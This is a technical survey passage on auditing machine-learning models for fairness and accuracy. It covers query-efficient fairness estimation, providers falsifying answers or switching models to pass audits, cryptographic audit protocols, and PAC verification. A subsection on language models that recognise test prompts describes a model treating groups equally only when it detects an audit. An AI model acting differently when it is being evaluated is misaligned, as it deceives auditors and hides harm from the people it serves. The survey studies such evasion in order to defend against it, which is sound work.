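Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, drop the assumption of a known hypothesis class and do not reconstruct the model. They start with models whose features are all yes-or-no, coded as 1 and −1, with decisions coded the same way. Any such model is a weighted sum of products of features. For instance, a model that approves only applicants with both a high income (x₁ = 1) and low debts (x₂ = 1) is

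h = −1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₁x₂/2.

The weights are called Fourier coefficients, and their squares always add up to 1.

A model with 20 features has more than a million coefficients, but often only a few are large. The auditor looks for these with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which comes from cryptography. The algorithm puts all the products in one bucket and splits the bucket according to whether a product includes the first feature. It uses queries to estimate the sum of squared coefficients in each half, discards any half whose sum is below a threshold, and splits the remaining buckets by the next feature. With a threshold of 0.04, at most 25 buckets can remain at any stage, because the squares add up to 1.

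The large coefficients determine, approximately, how often small changes to an applicant's record alter the decision. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, and each flips with probability 10%. The chance of a different decision is then (1 − s)/2, where s is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by 0.8 for every feature in its product. For the model above, s = 0.81 and the chance is 9.5%. (Ajarra and colleagues give s itself as the chance of a change. This must be a slip, since s is 1 when nothing flips.)

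They state that the number of queries grows with 1/ε for this kind of robustness and for a similar measure of individual fairness, but with 1/ε² for the demographic parity gap. Choosing queries does not reduce the number needed for the gap because estimating it does not require a search. If the groups are equally large, the gap equals the size of the coefficient for group membership alone, which the auditor can estimate from random cases. They also call their method manipulation-proof, but in a different sense, since they prove that a very large family of models shares nearly the same gap, and this family does not include every model that fits the answers.

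The experiments by Ajarra and colleagues are hard to interpret. They report a smaller error than random sampling in all nine combinations of dataset and model, such as 0.006 against 0.077 for the parity gap of a logistic regression on the COMPAS data. But the results for two of the three types of model are identical on the COMPAS and student data, which suggests a copying error. For robustness, they report an average error of up to 0.333 for random sampling with 1,000 samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, chance alone would practically never produce an error this large, so the baseline probably had another fault, and the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing queries.

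### Explanations as extra answers

A provider can also reduce the number of queries needed by returning explanations along with its decisions. A single counterfactual explanation is enough to tell whether a linear model uses a feature such as age, but Yadav and colleagues show that other types of explanation help less reliably.

An anchor explanation tells the auditor that the model makes the same decision throughout a region around a case, so the auditor can treat every point in the region as an answered query. But suppose the auditor knows that the lender uses an income cut-off, and asks about an applicant who earns $40,000. The lender approves, and truthfully adds that it approves everyone who earns between $40,000 and $60,000. The auditor could already have inferred this from the cut-off and the approval. In the worst case, therefore, anchors don't reduce the number of queries needed.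 In experiments with typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries as without them to learn a linear model of income on US census data.

For a decision tree, which reaches each decision through a series of questions about the features, the explanation is the path of questions and answers. The auditor checks whether the feature of interest is on the path. If not, the auditor changes one of the record's answers to explore another branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree, but the average over 1,000 runs was much lower:

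| Data and feature of interest | Questions and outcomes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All of these trees used the feature, so the averages show how quickly the auditor found it. To certify that a tree never uses a feature, the auditor would have to explore every branch. A tree can also split on gender and then reach the same decision either way, so the auditor should confirm a suspicious path with a pair of records that differ only in gender. Both methods assume that the provider's explanations are truthful.

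### Chosen queries for language models

Language models are too complex for an auditor to list all the models that fit a set of answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) approximates this version space with surrogates, which are small models trained to imitate the audited one. In each round, its method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), trains one surrogate to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and another to make it as small as possible. Both must match the audited model's scores to within 0.01 on every case queried so far. The two gaps form an interval, and its midpoint is the estimate. BAFA then queries the 16 cases on which the surrogates disagree most before starting the next round.

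The gap in these experiments is a difference in AUC, the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. To compute AUC, the auditor needs the true label of every case but doesn't need a decision threshold.

Hartmann and colleagues ran two audits, each with about 50,000 texts and 20 repetitions. In the first, they trained a hate speech detector on deliberately corrupted labels, which gave it an AUC gap of about 0.14 between comments about white people and comments about Black people. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, read short biographies and scored how likely each person was to be a professor. The gap between men and women was about 0.02 to 0.045.

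The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error fell below the tolerance. Stratified sampling draws random cases from each group in proportion to its size.

| Method | Hate speech, 0.02 | Hate speech, 0.05 | Biographies, 0.02 | Biographies, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
| Stratified sampling with surrogates | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
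| BAFA (chosen queries with surrogates) | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |

BAFA needed about 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling in the best case, but most of this reduction came from using surrogates rather than from choosing the queries. On hate speech with a tolerance of 0.02, adding surrogates to the same kind of random sample reduced the number of queries 13-fold, and choosing the queries reduced it about threefold more. On the biographies, the reductions were about 3.4-fold and 1.5-fold, respectively.

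These counts also depend on the true gap, which a real auditor doesn't know and so can't use to decide when to stop. Meeting the looser tolerance of 0.05 shows little on the biographies, because guessing a gap of zero without any queries would also meet it. BAFA was less accurate than stratified sampling there for the first 100 to 120 queries. It also needs far more computing, typically several hours on a graphics processor for each run.

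### When the surrogates cannot represent the model

In Yan and Zhang's theory, the interval always contains the true gap because the audited model is in the class and so remains in the version space. BAFA's interval is guaranteed to contain the true gap only if some surrogate can match the audited model's scores and has the same gap, and if training finds the largest and smallest gaps possible. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to find these extremes, so the interval can be too narrow even when the surrogates are flexible enough.

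Hartmann and colleagues checked how often the interval contained the true gap. The hate speech detector was a version of BERT, the same type of language model as the surrogates, and the interval contained its true gap in 95.4% to 99.9% of rounds, depending on how BAFA chose its queries. For GPT-4.1-mini, which is much larger and has a different design, the figure was only 33.3% to 37.0%. The true gap lay outside the interval by about 0.01 on average, which is within the tolerance of 0.02 but is between a fifth and a half of the gap itself. They accept that with such a mismatch between the model and the surrogates, the interval is "an operational proxy rather than a coverage guarantee". The detector result was observed on only one model, so it does not bound the error for other models.

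More queries do not necessarily correct the error caused by a wrong assumption about the model. If an auditor assumes that a lender uses only an income cut-off, but the lender also refuses some postcodes, the auditor can narrow the interval to a single value that is wrong by 20 points.

The auditor can guard against this by testing the reconstructed model on fresh random cases. Suppose the auditor predicts the lender's decisions for 300 random applicants before asking for them. If all 300 predictions are correct, the reconstruction disagrees with the real model on at most 1% of applicants, with 95% confidence. If the groups are equally large, Yan and Zhang's bound of α/p then puts its parity gap within 2 percentage points of the real model's, even if the assumed class was wrong. Random sampling alone could need about 9,200 applicants from each group for the same tolerance.

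One wrong prediction among the 300 would widen the margin to about 3.2 points, and there would be about 30 wrong predictions for the lender with the postcode rule. The check therefore saves queries only when the reconstruction is very accurate. It also applies only to the model that produced the answers, so it does not make the estimate manipulation-proof.

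## Does the result hold if the provider changes its answers or its model?

Most guarantees assume that the auditor sees the model's real answers and that the model stays the same after the audit. A lender can break the first assumption by reporting approvals for applicants its real model refuses, and the second by replacing the model later. A false answer contradicts the decision the same applicant would get as a customer, so an auditor who learns that decision some other way can expose the lie. A lender that replaces its model after an honest audit leaves no such contradiction, because its answers were true when it gave them.

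Providers react to what regulators look at. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes internal documents about Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta knew Japanese regulators were searching the library for scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and then none for four days. Japan did not impose the advertiser checks Meta had feared.

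Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. If so, the regulators' searches returned accurate results. But those results no longer showed how common scams were overall, because Meta had concentrated on the places it expected regulators to search. Comparing the library with the live platforms would not have revealed this, so the regulators would have needed searches that Meta could not predict.

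### How few false answers are enough

Suppose the auditor submits 400 applicants, 200 from each group, and the lender knows that the queries come from an auditor. If the lender reports one refusal in group B as an approval, that group's approval rate rises by 1/200, and the demographic parity gap narrows by half a percentage point. Two false answers therefore hide a gap of 0.01. In general, Godinot and colleagues show that a provider must falsify at least

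(true gap − permitted gap) × (size of the smaller group in the audit set)

answers, rounded up. To bring a 20-point gap down to a limit of 10 points, the lender needs 20 false answers. If group B supplied only 40 of the 400 applicants, four would be enough.

The auditor can defend itself by including check cases, or canaries, whose real decisions it already knows. It might have obtained them earlier through the lender's public website. If the lender falsifies m of n answers, and each of k check cases has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching a lie is

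1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k.

With 20 check cases that the lender cannot recognise, the chance of catching at least one of two false answers among 400 is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. To raise it to 95%, the auditor would have to already know the real decisions for 311 of the 400 applicants. If 20 answers are false, 20 check cases give a 64% chance of catching at least one, but this falls to 40% if the lender recognises half of the check cases.

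### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that prevents the provider from tailoring its lies to the audit set:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 applicants.
2. The lender runs its model on all of them, stores the answers, and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits the lender to those answers.
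3. The auditor picks 400 of the applicants at random and retrieves their answers by private information retrieval, which hides the choice from the lender.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and compares it with the permitted one.

In a simplified version of private information retrieval, the auditor sends an encrypted 1 for the applicant whose answer it wants and an encrypted 0 for every other applicant. The encryption lets the lender do arithmetic on these numbers without reading them. The lender multiplies each stored answer by the matching number and adds up the results. Every term is zero except the one the auditor wants, so the auditor decrypts the sum to get the answer. The security depends on the difficulty of learning with errors, the same problem about noisy equations that makes some subgroup audits hard.

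With 128 KiB of stored answers, enough for about a million yes-or-no decisions, one retrieval took about a millisecond and used 8 KiB of traffic. With 8 GiB, it took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude preparation, and the lender also has to run its model on the whole candidate set. Godinot and colleagues state that the auditor learns only the answers it selects. But in their scheme the lender's reply covers a whole column of its table of answers, so keeping the rest of the column secret seems to require a further safeguard.

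The lender can still falsify answers throughout the candidate set. Since it does not know which applicants the auditor will pick, it needs a safety margin

γ = √(2·ln(4/δ)/n_min),

where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. The theorem states that the lender passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it falsifies

(true gap − permitted gap + γ) × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set.

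Godinot and colleagues treat this number as how many answers a lender must falsify to pass, but the theorem proves only that this many is enough. A clever lender might need fewer. The same reasoning gives a minimum if −γ replaces +γ, and a lender that falsifies fewer answers than that will fail with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither number is useful for small audits. With 200 people from each group and δ = 0.05, γ is 21 percentage points, which is more than the lender's entire gap. With 20,000 from each group, γ would be about 2 points.

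The experiments used models trained on credit default data, the COMPAS data and a collection of social media posts to calculate how many false answers a provider would need to hide half of its gap. The audit set was half the size of the candidate set. The table shows three of the seven settings, with 50 check cases that each had an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

| Data and groups | True gap (points) | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden audit set | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, hidden |
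|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, gender | 2.8 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Social media posts, language | 0.8 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection in most settings, but this depends on how the provider cheats. In all seven settings γ was larger than the permitted gap, so the provider could not reach the theorem's target, and the calculation assumed that it would remove its gap completely. Hiding the whole gap takes twice as large a share of false answers as hiding half of it, which explains the doubling. A provider could give fewer false answers. On the COMPAS data, a large-sample approximation suggests that about 94 would give it the experiment's intended 80% chance of passing. The chance of detection would then be about 75%, not much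 higher than in an ordinary audit.

The protocol still depends on some of the original assumptions. The digest stops the lender from changing its stored answers, but only the check cases test whether those answers came from the model it uses on customers. The candidate set still has to resemble the real applicants, and a regulator still needs the power to make the lender take part.

### Knowledge that the provider lacks

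An auditor who doesn't know any of the real decisions may still know what plausible answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) calls this the auditor's prior and defines it as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to see. The auditor treats the provider as dishonest if its answers fit none of these models.

This fails if the provider knows the prior. The provider can then pick a model that is both plausible under the prior and fair, answer the auditor with that model, and use another for its customers. Such a model exists unless every plausible model is unfair, in which case the auditor could declare the provider unfair without an audit. If the prior comes from a public dataset or an announced hypothesis class, the auditor therefore cannot catch a provider that is willing to give false answers.

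A private set of labelled cases offers some protection against falsified answers. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 applicants, half from each group, and secretly knows who repaid. The lender's model errs on 21% of applicants, and the auditor rejects any set of answers with an error rate above 25%. To hide 10 percentage points of the gap between the groups, the lender must falsify 50 answers. If the model was right about all 50 applicants, falsifying those answers would raise the error rate to 26%, and the auditor would reject the set. But the lender can choose borderline applicants, on whom its model is right only about half the time. About 25 of the falsified answers will then match the true outcome, and the error rate will stay near 21%.

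Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also calculate the chance of detection under a simple geometric model. Each set of n answers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the plausible ones fill a ball around the true labels. The chance depends on n and on how far the labels are from the nearest perfectly fair answers, compared with the radius of the ball. If the labels themselves have no gap between the groups, the chance is zero. If the two distances are equal, it is one. (The published formula for intermediate cases appears to have a minus sign where the geometry requires a plus. With 1,000 answers and a ratio of 0.05, it gives a probability of 125%, while the corrected version gives about 52%.)

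In experiments on census data and photographs of celebrities, they adapted standard methods for making models fairer and used them to falsify answers. These methods could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set the auditor's threshold at the error rate of the best model they had trained, and varied the number of labelled cases from 100 to 5,000. When the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling, which models do accurately, the gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three settings shown, two of which predicted employment, some of the gap remained hidden however many cases the auditor used. Private labels therefore protect an auditor less on hard tasks, such as predicting whether someone will repay a loan.

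### Language models that recognise a test

A language model's answers could mislead an auditor even without any instruction from the provider. Audit prompts are often formulaic, and a model that has learned to respond cautiously to such prompts may answer them differently from ordinary requests. Suppose a model has a 20-point gap between two groups in everyday use, but recognises 80% of an auditor's prompts as tests and treats both groups equally on those. The auditor will measure a gap of about 4 points, and adding more prompts of the same kind will reduce the sampling error without correcting the estimate.

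Private information retrieval would not help, because the model still receives every prompt in the candidate set. A better check would use requests from the provider's logs and the answers users received. If the gap in the logs is much larger than the gap on comparable test prompts, the auditor has reason to distrust the test.

### Explanations that are hard to check

Explanations save queries only if they are truthful. If the lender returns a counterfactual explanation, the auditor can submit the counterfactual record and check whether it gets the opposite decision. It is much harder to confirm that no record more similar to the original would also get the opposite decision.

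*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that consist of a region around a case and a simple rule that supposedly matches the model there. For example, the lender might tell an applicant that, among people with incomes and debts similar to theirs, it approves those whose income is more than twice their debt. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation for each, and checks whether each explanation's rule matches the decisions about other applicants in its region.

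This works only if the sample contains other applicants in the region. If λ is the share of the population in the smallest region, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no auditor can do much better in the worst case. Their own method estimates the share of bad explanations, meaning those whose rule is wrong for more than a fraction γ of the people in its region. It needs on the order of

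1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the relative tolerance on γ and ε₂ is the tolerance on the share. If every region covers at least 1% of applicants, and γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1, this is about a million.

Regions can be far smaller when a model uses many features. In one constructed example, the cases lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite on the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation within a ball must either be wrong about at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one person in a billion.

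The result assumes that the auditor cannot choose its queries. An auditor with black-box access could invent applicants inside a region and test the rule on them, if it could make them realistic and the lender answered truthfully. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations cannot verify the explanations in high-dimensional settings, and that a third party would need more access to the model. Large regions, which some methods produce for simple tabular data, are easier to check. Even an explanation that matches the model's decisions can mislead people about the reasons for them.

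### Switching models after the audit

The auditor can repeat its queries later, so a lender that switches models has to make sure the new model gives the same answers to those queries. A manipulation-proof estimate limits how much the gap can change under this constraint, but the limit is very weak for flexible models.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a provider whose models could produce any pattern of decisions. Suppose the auditor queries 200 of the 1,000 people in each group, and finds that the lender approves 100 in group A and 60 in group B. A later model could approve all the other members of group A and refuse all the others in group B, for a gap of 84 points. It could also do the reverse, for a gap of 76 points in group B's favour. The width of this range, 160 points, is the unqueried share of group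 A plus the unqueried share of group B:

range = 2 − (share of A queried + share of B queried).

The range depends only on how many people the auditor queries in each group, so no strategy for choosing them beats random sampling. The same holds if the auditor doesn't know the hypothesis class, because the auditor then has to allow for every pattern.

Real models cannot produce every pattern, so the researchers tested linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees with 500 combinations of settings. They measured each type's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, and audited 10% of each dataset. The higher the capacity, the more the gap could change after the audit. On a dataset of 22,268 people's incomes, linear models allowed little change, while some tree-based models allowed close to the maximum. On a dataset of 395 students, even linear models were flexible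 enough to be hard to audit.

For a high-capacity model, the auditor therefore needs evidence that the provider still uses the audited model. Cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs can supply some of this evidence. If the provider has changed the model, the auditor can test the new one directly with fresh random queries.

### Updates that keep the gap the same

Requiring a provider to repeat every audited answer could prevent it from making useful updates to its model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* proposes a looser condition that lets any decision change as long as the demographic parity gap stays the same. The provider tells the auditor which class of models it might switch to, such as neural networks of a certain size. The auditor then looks for the models in that class that have the same gap as the current one, called the prospect class.

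The search uses an optimisation oracle, a program that finds the model whose gap on a sample is closest to the current model's. If the current gap is 20 points and three candidates have gaps of 12, 19 and 31 points, the oracle returns the one with a gap of 19. A weak audit only has to find one suitable model, while a strong audit has to identify all of them.

For a weak audit with N candidate models, about (18/ε²)·ln(8N/δ) cases are enough. With 1,000 candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 86,000 cases, whereas estimating the current gap alone would take 1,476 applicants per group. The auditor needs the larger sample to estimate all the candidates' gaps accurately at the same time.

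For infinite classes, the SP dimension (for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity) replaces ln N. It resembles the VC dimension but counts patterns of decisions as one if they have the same effect on the groups. For example, a straight-line rule on two features can label two people from group A and one from group B in eight ways, but these produce only five different gaps (−100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 points). The SP dimension is then the base-2 logarithm of five, about 2.3, while the VC dimension is 3. The general definition does not simply count gaps, since for two people from each group its formula gives 12, although only five gaps are possible. The number of cases needed for a weak audit grows in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε², up to logarithmic factors, and no finite number is enough if the VC dimension is infinite.

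The experiments were small, replacing a logistic regression with neural networks or random forests and using a finite sample of models from each class. With 1,000 labelled cases, the reported error in the gap was 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student data, although the accompanying text gives an error below a tolerance of 0.5 points. The method can authorise an update the lender announces, but it also relies on the lender to name the right class and choose a model from the prospect class, so secret updates would go undetected.

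### How long an audit of a language model lasts

Companies that use a language model through an online service often cannot control when it changes. Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs (for example, by adding a safety filter), from product drift, in which the provider replaces or withdraws the model.

Of the four models Facchini audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, the dated version of GPT-4.1, had a different pattern of biases. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, although this change was not significant when Facchini treated each founder's name as the unit of analysis. A repeat five weeks later gave 0.38, so the drop was much larger than the variation between the two later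 runs. It is impossible to tell from the outputs whether the provider changed the model itself or only the way it ran.

An audit of one model may also lead auditors to choose the wrong measure for its successor. The older DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. In its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000. An auditor who compared only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

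Facchini also examined the documents of five providers and one hosting company. Their stated notice periods for withdrawing a generally available model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave only three months' notice for one model, although the stated period for that model was six months. Google kept the name of one Gemini model working but redirected requests for it to a newer model.

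An audit counts for a year under Local Law 144. Facchini's results show that this can be too long, because one of the newer models, Claude Fable 5.1, changed significantly within five weeks. But three rounds of testing cannot establish how long an audit's findings hold. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, and that every response identify the version that produced it. A version number would show that the model had been replaced, but it would show a new safety filter or default setting only if the provider also changed the number for those.

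## Can a provider prove that its model is close to the best available?

An auditor can estimate a model's error rate from a random sample, but to judge whether a rate of 15% is good, the auditor also has to know the lowest error rate achievable in some hypothesis class.

Estimating the model's own error rate takes far less data than estimating the lowest error rate in a class. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 labelled applicants are enough to estimate the model's error rate to within 1 percentage point with δ = 0.05, whatever the model. The lowest error rate in a class depends on every model in it, and some of them will fit a sample by luck. A class of VC dimension d can match the outcomes of some set of d applicants perfectly, even if repayment is a coin toss and no model can do better than 50%. An auditor without help therefore needs a sample of order d/ε² to find a nearly optimal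 model.

This problem does not arise if the auditor knows that the class contains a perfect model. The auditor then only has to check that the proposed model's error rate is below ε, and the sample size needed for that does not depend on d. But a lender's regulator has no reason to expect a perfect model, because two people with identical records can have different outcomes.

### PAC verification

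Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the provider can supply the missing information in a form that the auditor can check cheaply. In PAC verification (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the provider proposes a model h and claims that

error(h) ≤ lowest error in the class + ε.

Completeness and soundness may each fail with probability at most δ. The auditor and the honest provider must both be able to finish their work in a reasonable time, but a dishonest provider may have unlimited computing power. A weaker version, α-PAC verification, replaces the lowest error with α times the lowest error.

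A cryptographic proof that the lender ran its training program correctly would not show that its model is close to the best in the class, because a correct run on skewed data can produce a poor model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) addresses a separate task, verifying a model's measured score. The difficult part of PAC verification is showing that no model in the class does much better than the lender's.

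### A certificate for one cut-off

Suppose each model in the class approves everyone who earns at least a certain amount, and the lender proposes a cut-off of $30,000. The table gives invented figures for four cut-offs, as shares of all applicants.

| Cut-off | Repayers below it (wrongly refused) | Defaulters at or above it (wrongly approved) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5% | 19% | 24% |
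| $25,000 | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| $30,000 | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| $35,000 | 20% | 3% | 23% |

To show that no cut-off does much better than 20%, the lender points to two regions. Region A contains the repayers who earn less than $25,000, and region B contains the defaulters who earn $25,000 or more. Each makes up 11% of applicants. Any cut-off at or below $25,000 approves everyone in B, and any cut-off at or above $25,000 refuses everyone in A. Every cut-off therefore errs on at least 11% of applicants.

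Goldwasser and colleagues call this a certificate of loss. The auditor checks it in three steps:

1. Estimate the error rate of the proposed model from a random sample.
2. Estimate the shares of applicants in A and B, and reject if they differ noticeably from the lender's claims.
3. Accept if the model's error rate is at most twice the claimed share, plus a small tolerance.

Here the auditor accepts, because 20% is less than twice 11%. A lender that proposed a model with a 30% error rate would need two regions that each contain about 15% of applicants, and no such regions exist. Region A would have to extend past $30,000 to include that many, and region B, which can't start below the point where A ends, would then contain at most 6%. If the lender invented the shares, the auditor's sample would show different ones.

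An honest lender can always find suitable regions if incomes vary continuously. As the cut-off rises, the share of wrongly refused applicants grows and the share of wrongly approved ones shrinks, so at some income the two are equal. The error rate at that cut-off is twice either share, and it can't be below the lowest error rate in the class. The errors in each region therefore amount to at least half of the lowest error rate. But the certificate in the example would be just as valid if the best cut-off had an error rate of 11%, so the auditor can conclude only that the lender's error rate is at most about twice the lowest.

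### Checking many cut-offs at once

For a single cut-off, the auditor could find a good model with about as much data as it takes to check the certificate, so the certificate saves a meaningful amount of data only for larger classes. Suppose the lender sets a separate income cut-off in each of d districts, which gives a class of VC dimension d. The certificate then consists of d pairs of regions with their claimed shares, and the sum of the shares in the A regions is a lower limit on the error rate of every model in the class.

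The auditor places each sampled applicant in one of 2d + 1 categories (the 2d regions and "everyone else") and tests whether the sample fits the distribution the lender claims. Statisticians call this identity testing. It takes a sample of order √d, while estimating each share accurately would take a sample of order d.

For example, suppose a provider claims that applicants are spread evenly over 10,000 categories. A sample of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs, and each pair shares a category with probability 1/10,000, so the auditor should find about 50 matching pairs. If half of the categories were empty and applicants were spread evenly over the rest, there would be about 100. The auditor can therefore detect the false claim even though at least nine-tenths of the categories have no one in the sample. Identifying the empty categories would take far more data.

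Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an auditor without the provider's help would need at least on the order of d/log d cases to find a model within a factor of two of the best, or to estimate the lowest error rate. The saving therefore comes from the certificate rather than the weaker guarantee.

However, their bound on the auditor's sample is of order √d·log(d)/ε⁶. With a tolerance ε of 0.1, and ignoring constants, this is smaller than the sample needed for learning only once d reaches the tens of billions. They believe a better test would replace ε⁶ with ε². The honest provider also has to collect on the order of d³ samples, more than it would need to train the model, because the test may reject a certificate with small inaccuracies.

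### Removing the factor of two

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) gives a protocol that verifies the original inequality for a related class of models, each of which approves applicants in up to d income ranges and refuses everyone else. The provider divides applicants into d/ε narrow income bands of equal size and reports how many people in each band repay. The auditor tests this description against a random sample, then uses it to work out the best set of ranges.

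The bands lose little information because d ranges have only 2d edges. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, there are 1,000 bands, each with 0.1% of applicants. At most 20 bands contain an edge, so the description leaves the error rate of any set of ranges uncertain by at most 2 percentage points. Narrower bands would reduce this uncertainty. The auditor needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 cases. Ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 cases for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, compared with a million for learning.

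*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) explains why such a protocol can use an imperfect description of the population. Each model in a suitable class only needs to have about the same average on the described population as on the real one. The auditor can then calculate every model's approximate error rate from the description. The most direct test of this condition takes a sample of order d/ε², which saves nothing, so a useful protocol needs a class with a faster test. Bun and colleagues find such a test for unions of separate multidimensional rectangles. A lender's rule of this kind might approve applicants whose income, debt and age all fall within one set of limits or all fall within another.

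### Questions whose answers the auditor knows

An auditor may also have weaker access to data than the provider. Goldwasser and colleagues study a provider that can look up the correct label for any input and an auditor that has only random labelled cases. Such a provider could be a manufacturer that can test any combination of settings in its laboratory, but not a lender, because a lender can't observe whether an invented applicant would repay.

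The features are yes-or-no and each combination is equally likely. The class contains Fourier-sparse functions, which are weighted sums of a few products of features. Once the auditor knows which products have large weights in the correct labelling, it can estimate those weights from random cases. Finding the products from random cases alone is intractable under a standard cryptographic assumption. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find them, but it needs labels for cases it chooses.

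The auditor therefore runs the algorithm itself and asks the provider for the answers. Extra products on the resulting list do no harm, but a provider could give false answers to keep an important one off it. To prevent this, the auditor hides cases whose labels it already knows among the queries:

1. The auditor takes a few of its labelled cases, secretly picks one feature, and flips that feature in each of them.
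2. It considers all the inputs it can make by combining the flipped cases, where a feature is "yes" if it is "yes" in an odd number of the combined cases. It sends the provider a scrambled description of this set.
3. The provider takes every input in the set, flips each of the features in turn, and returns the label of each result.
4. Flipping the secret feature a second time restores the auditor's original cases, so their labels are among the answers. The auditor rejects if any of them is wrong.

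The provider can't tell which feature the auditor picked or which inputs the auditor already knew. A few false answers don't change the result, because the algorithm takes majority votes. If the provider falsifies more than a fraction τ/4 of the answers for some feature, the auditor catches it with probability at least τ/(4n) in each round, where n is the number of features and τ is the smallest weight that counts as large. Repeating the procedure makes detection very likely.

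For a small problem, the published bounds can require more queries than there are possible inputs. With 40 features, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the auditor hides 24 known cases among some 670 million queries in each round and needs several thousand rounds. The provider would have to answer trillions of queries, compared with about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. The protocol becomes worthwhile with more features, because the number of queries grows roughly with the cube of the number of features, while the number of possible inputs doubles with each new feature.

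*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives protocols in which the number of random cases the auditor needs does not depend on the total number of features. To find the t largest weights approximately, the auditor needs a number of cases that depends only on t and the tolerance. For models that use only k of the n features, the auditor needs on the order of 2^k cases. A model that used 5 features would take a constant multiple of 32 cases, whether the records had 50 features or 50,000.

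The third protocol covers a class of shallow logical circuits that no one knew how to learn efficiently from random cases, even with perfectly consistent labels. Its guarantee is looser because the accepted model's error rate may exceed the lowest by a factor that grows slowly with n. The number of cases grows faster than any fixed power of n.

Gur and colleagues show that these results depend on requiring the honest provider to be efficient. Without that requirement, a constant number of labelled cases is enough for any class when the correct label is a fixed function of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues give the basic reason. A provider able to work out the whole function could send it to the auditor, who would test it on a few cases. A provider that cannot find the function could not use this protocol.

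### How much can verification save?

Mutreja and Shafer prove that, for any class of VC dimension d, a verification protocol that works for every distribution requires the auditor to draw a sample of at least order √d. They consider d applicants whom the class can label in every possible way, and two worlds. In the first, repayment is a fresh coin toss each time an applicant appears, so every model errs half the time. In the second, each applicant always has the same outcome, so some model in the class makes no errors.

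As long as no applicant appears twice in the auditor's sample, the outcomes look equally random in both worlds. By the birthday paradox, a repeat becomes likely only when the sample size is of order √d. A group of 23 people has an even chance of including a shared birthday, and with d = 1,000,000, a sample of about 1,200 cases has an even chance of including a repeat. The provider can't settle the question for the auditor, because a dishonest provider in the second world could act as if it were in the first and present a model with a 50% error rate as the best available. Mutreja and Shafer (2023) later raised the bound to the order of √d/ε² by making the second world only slightly more predictable than the first.

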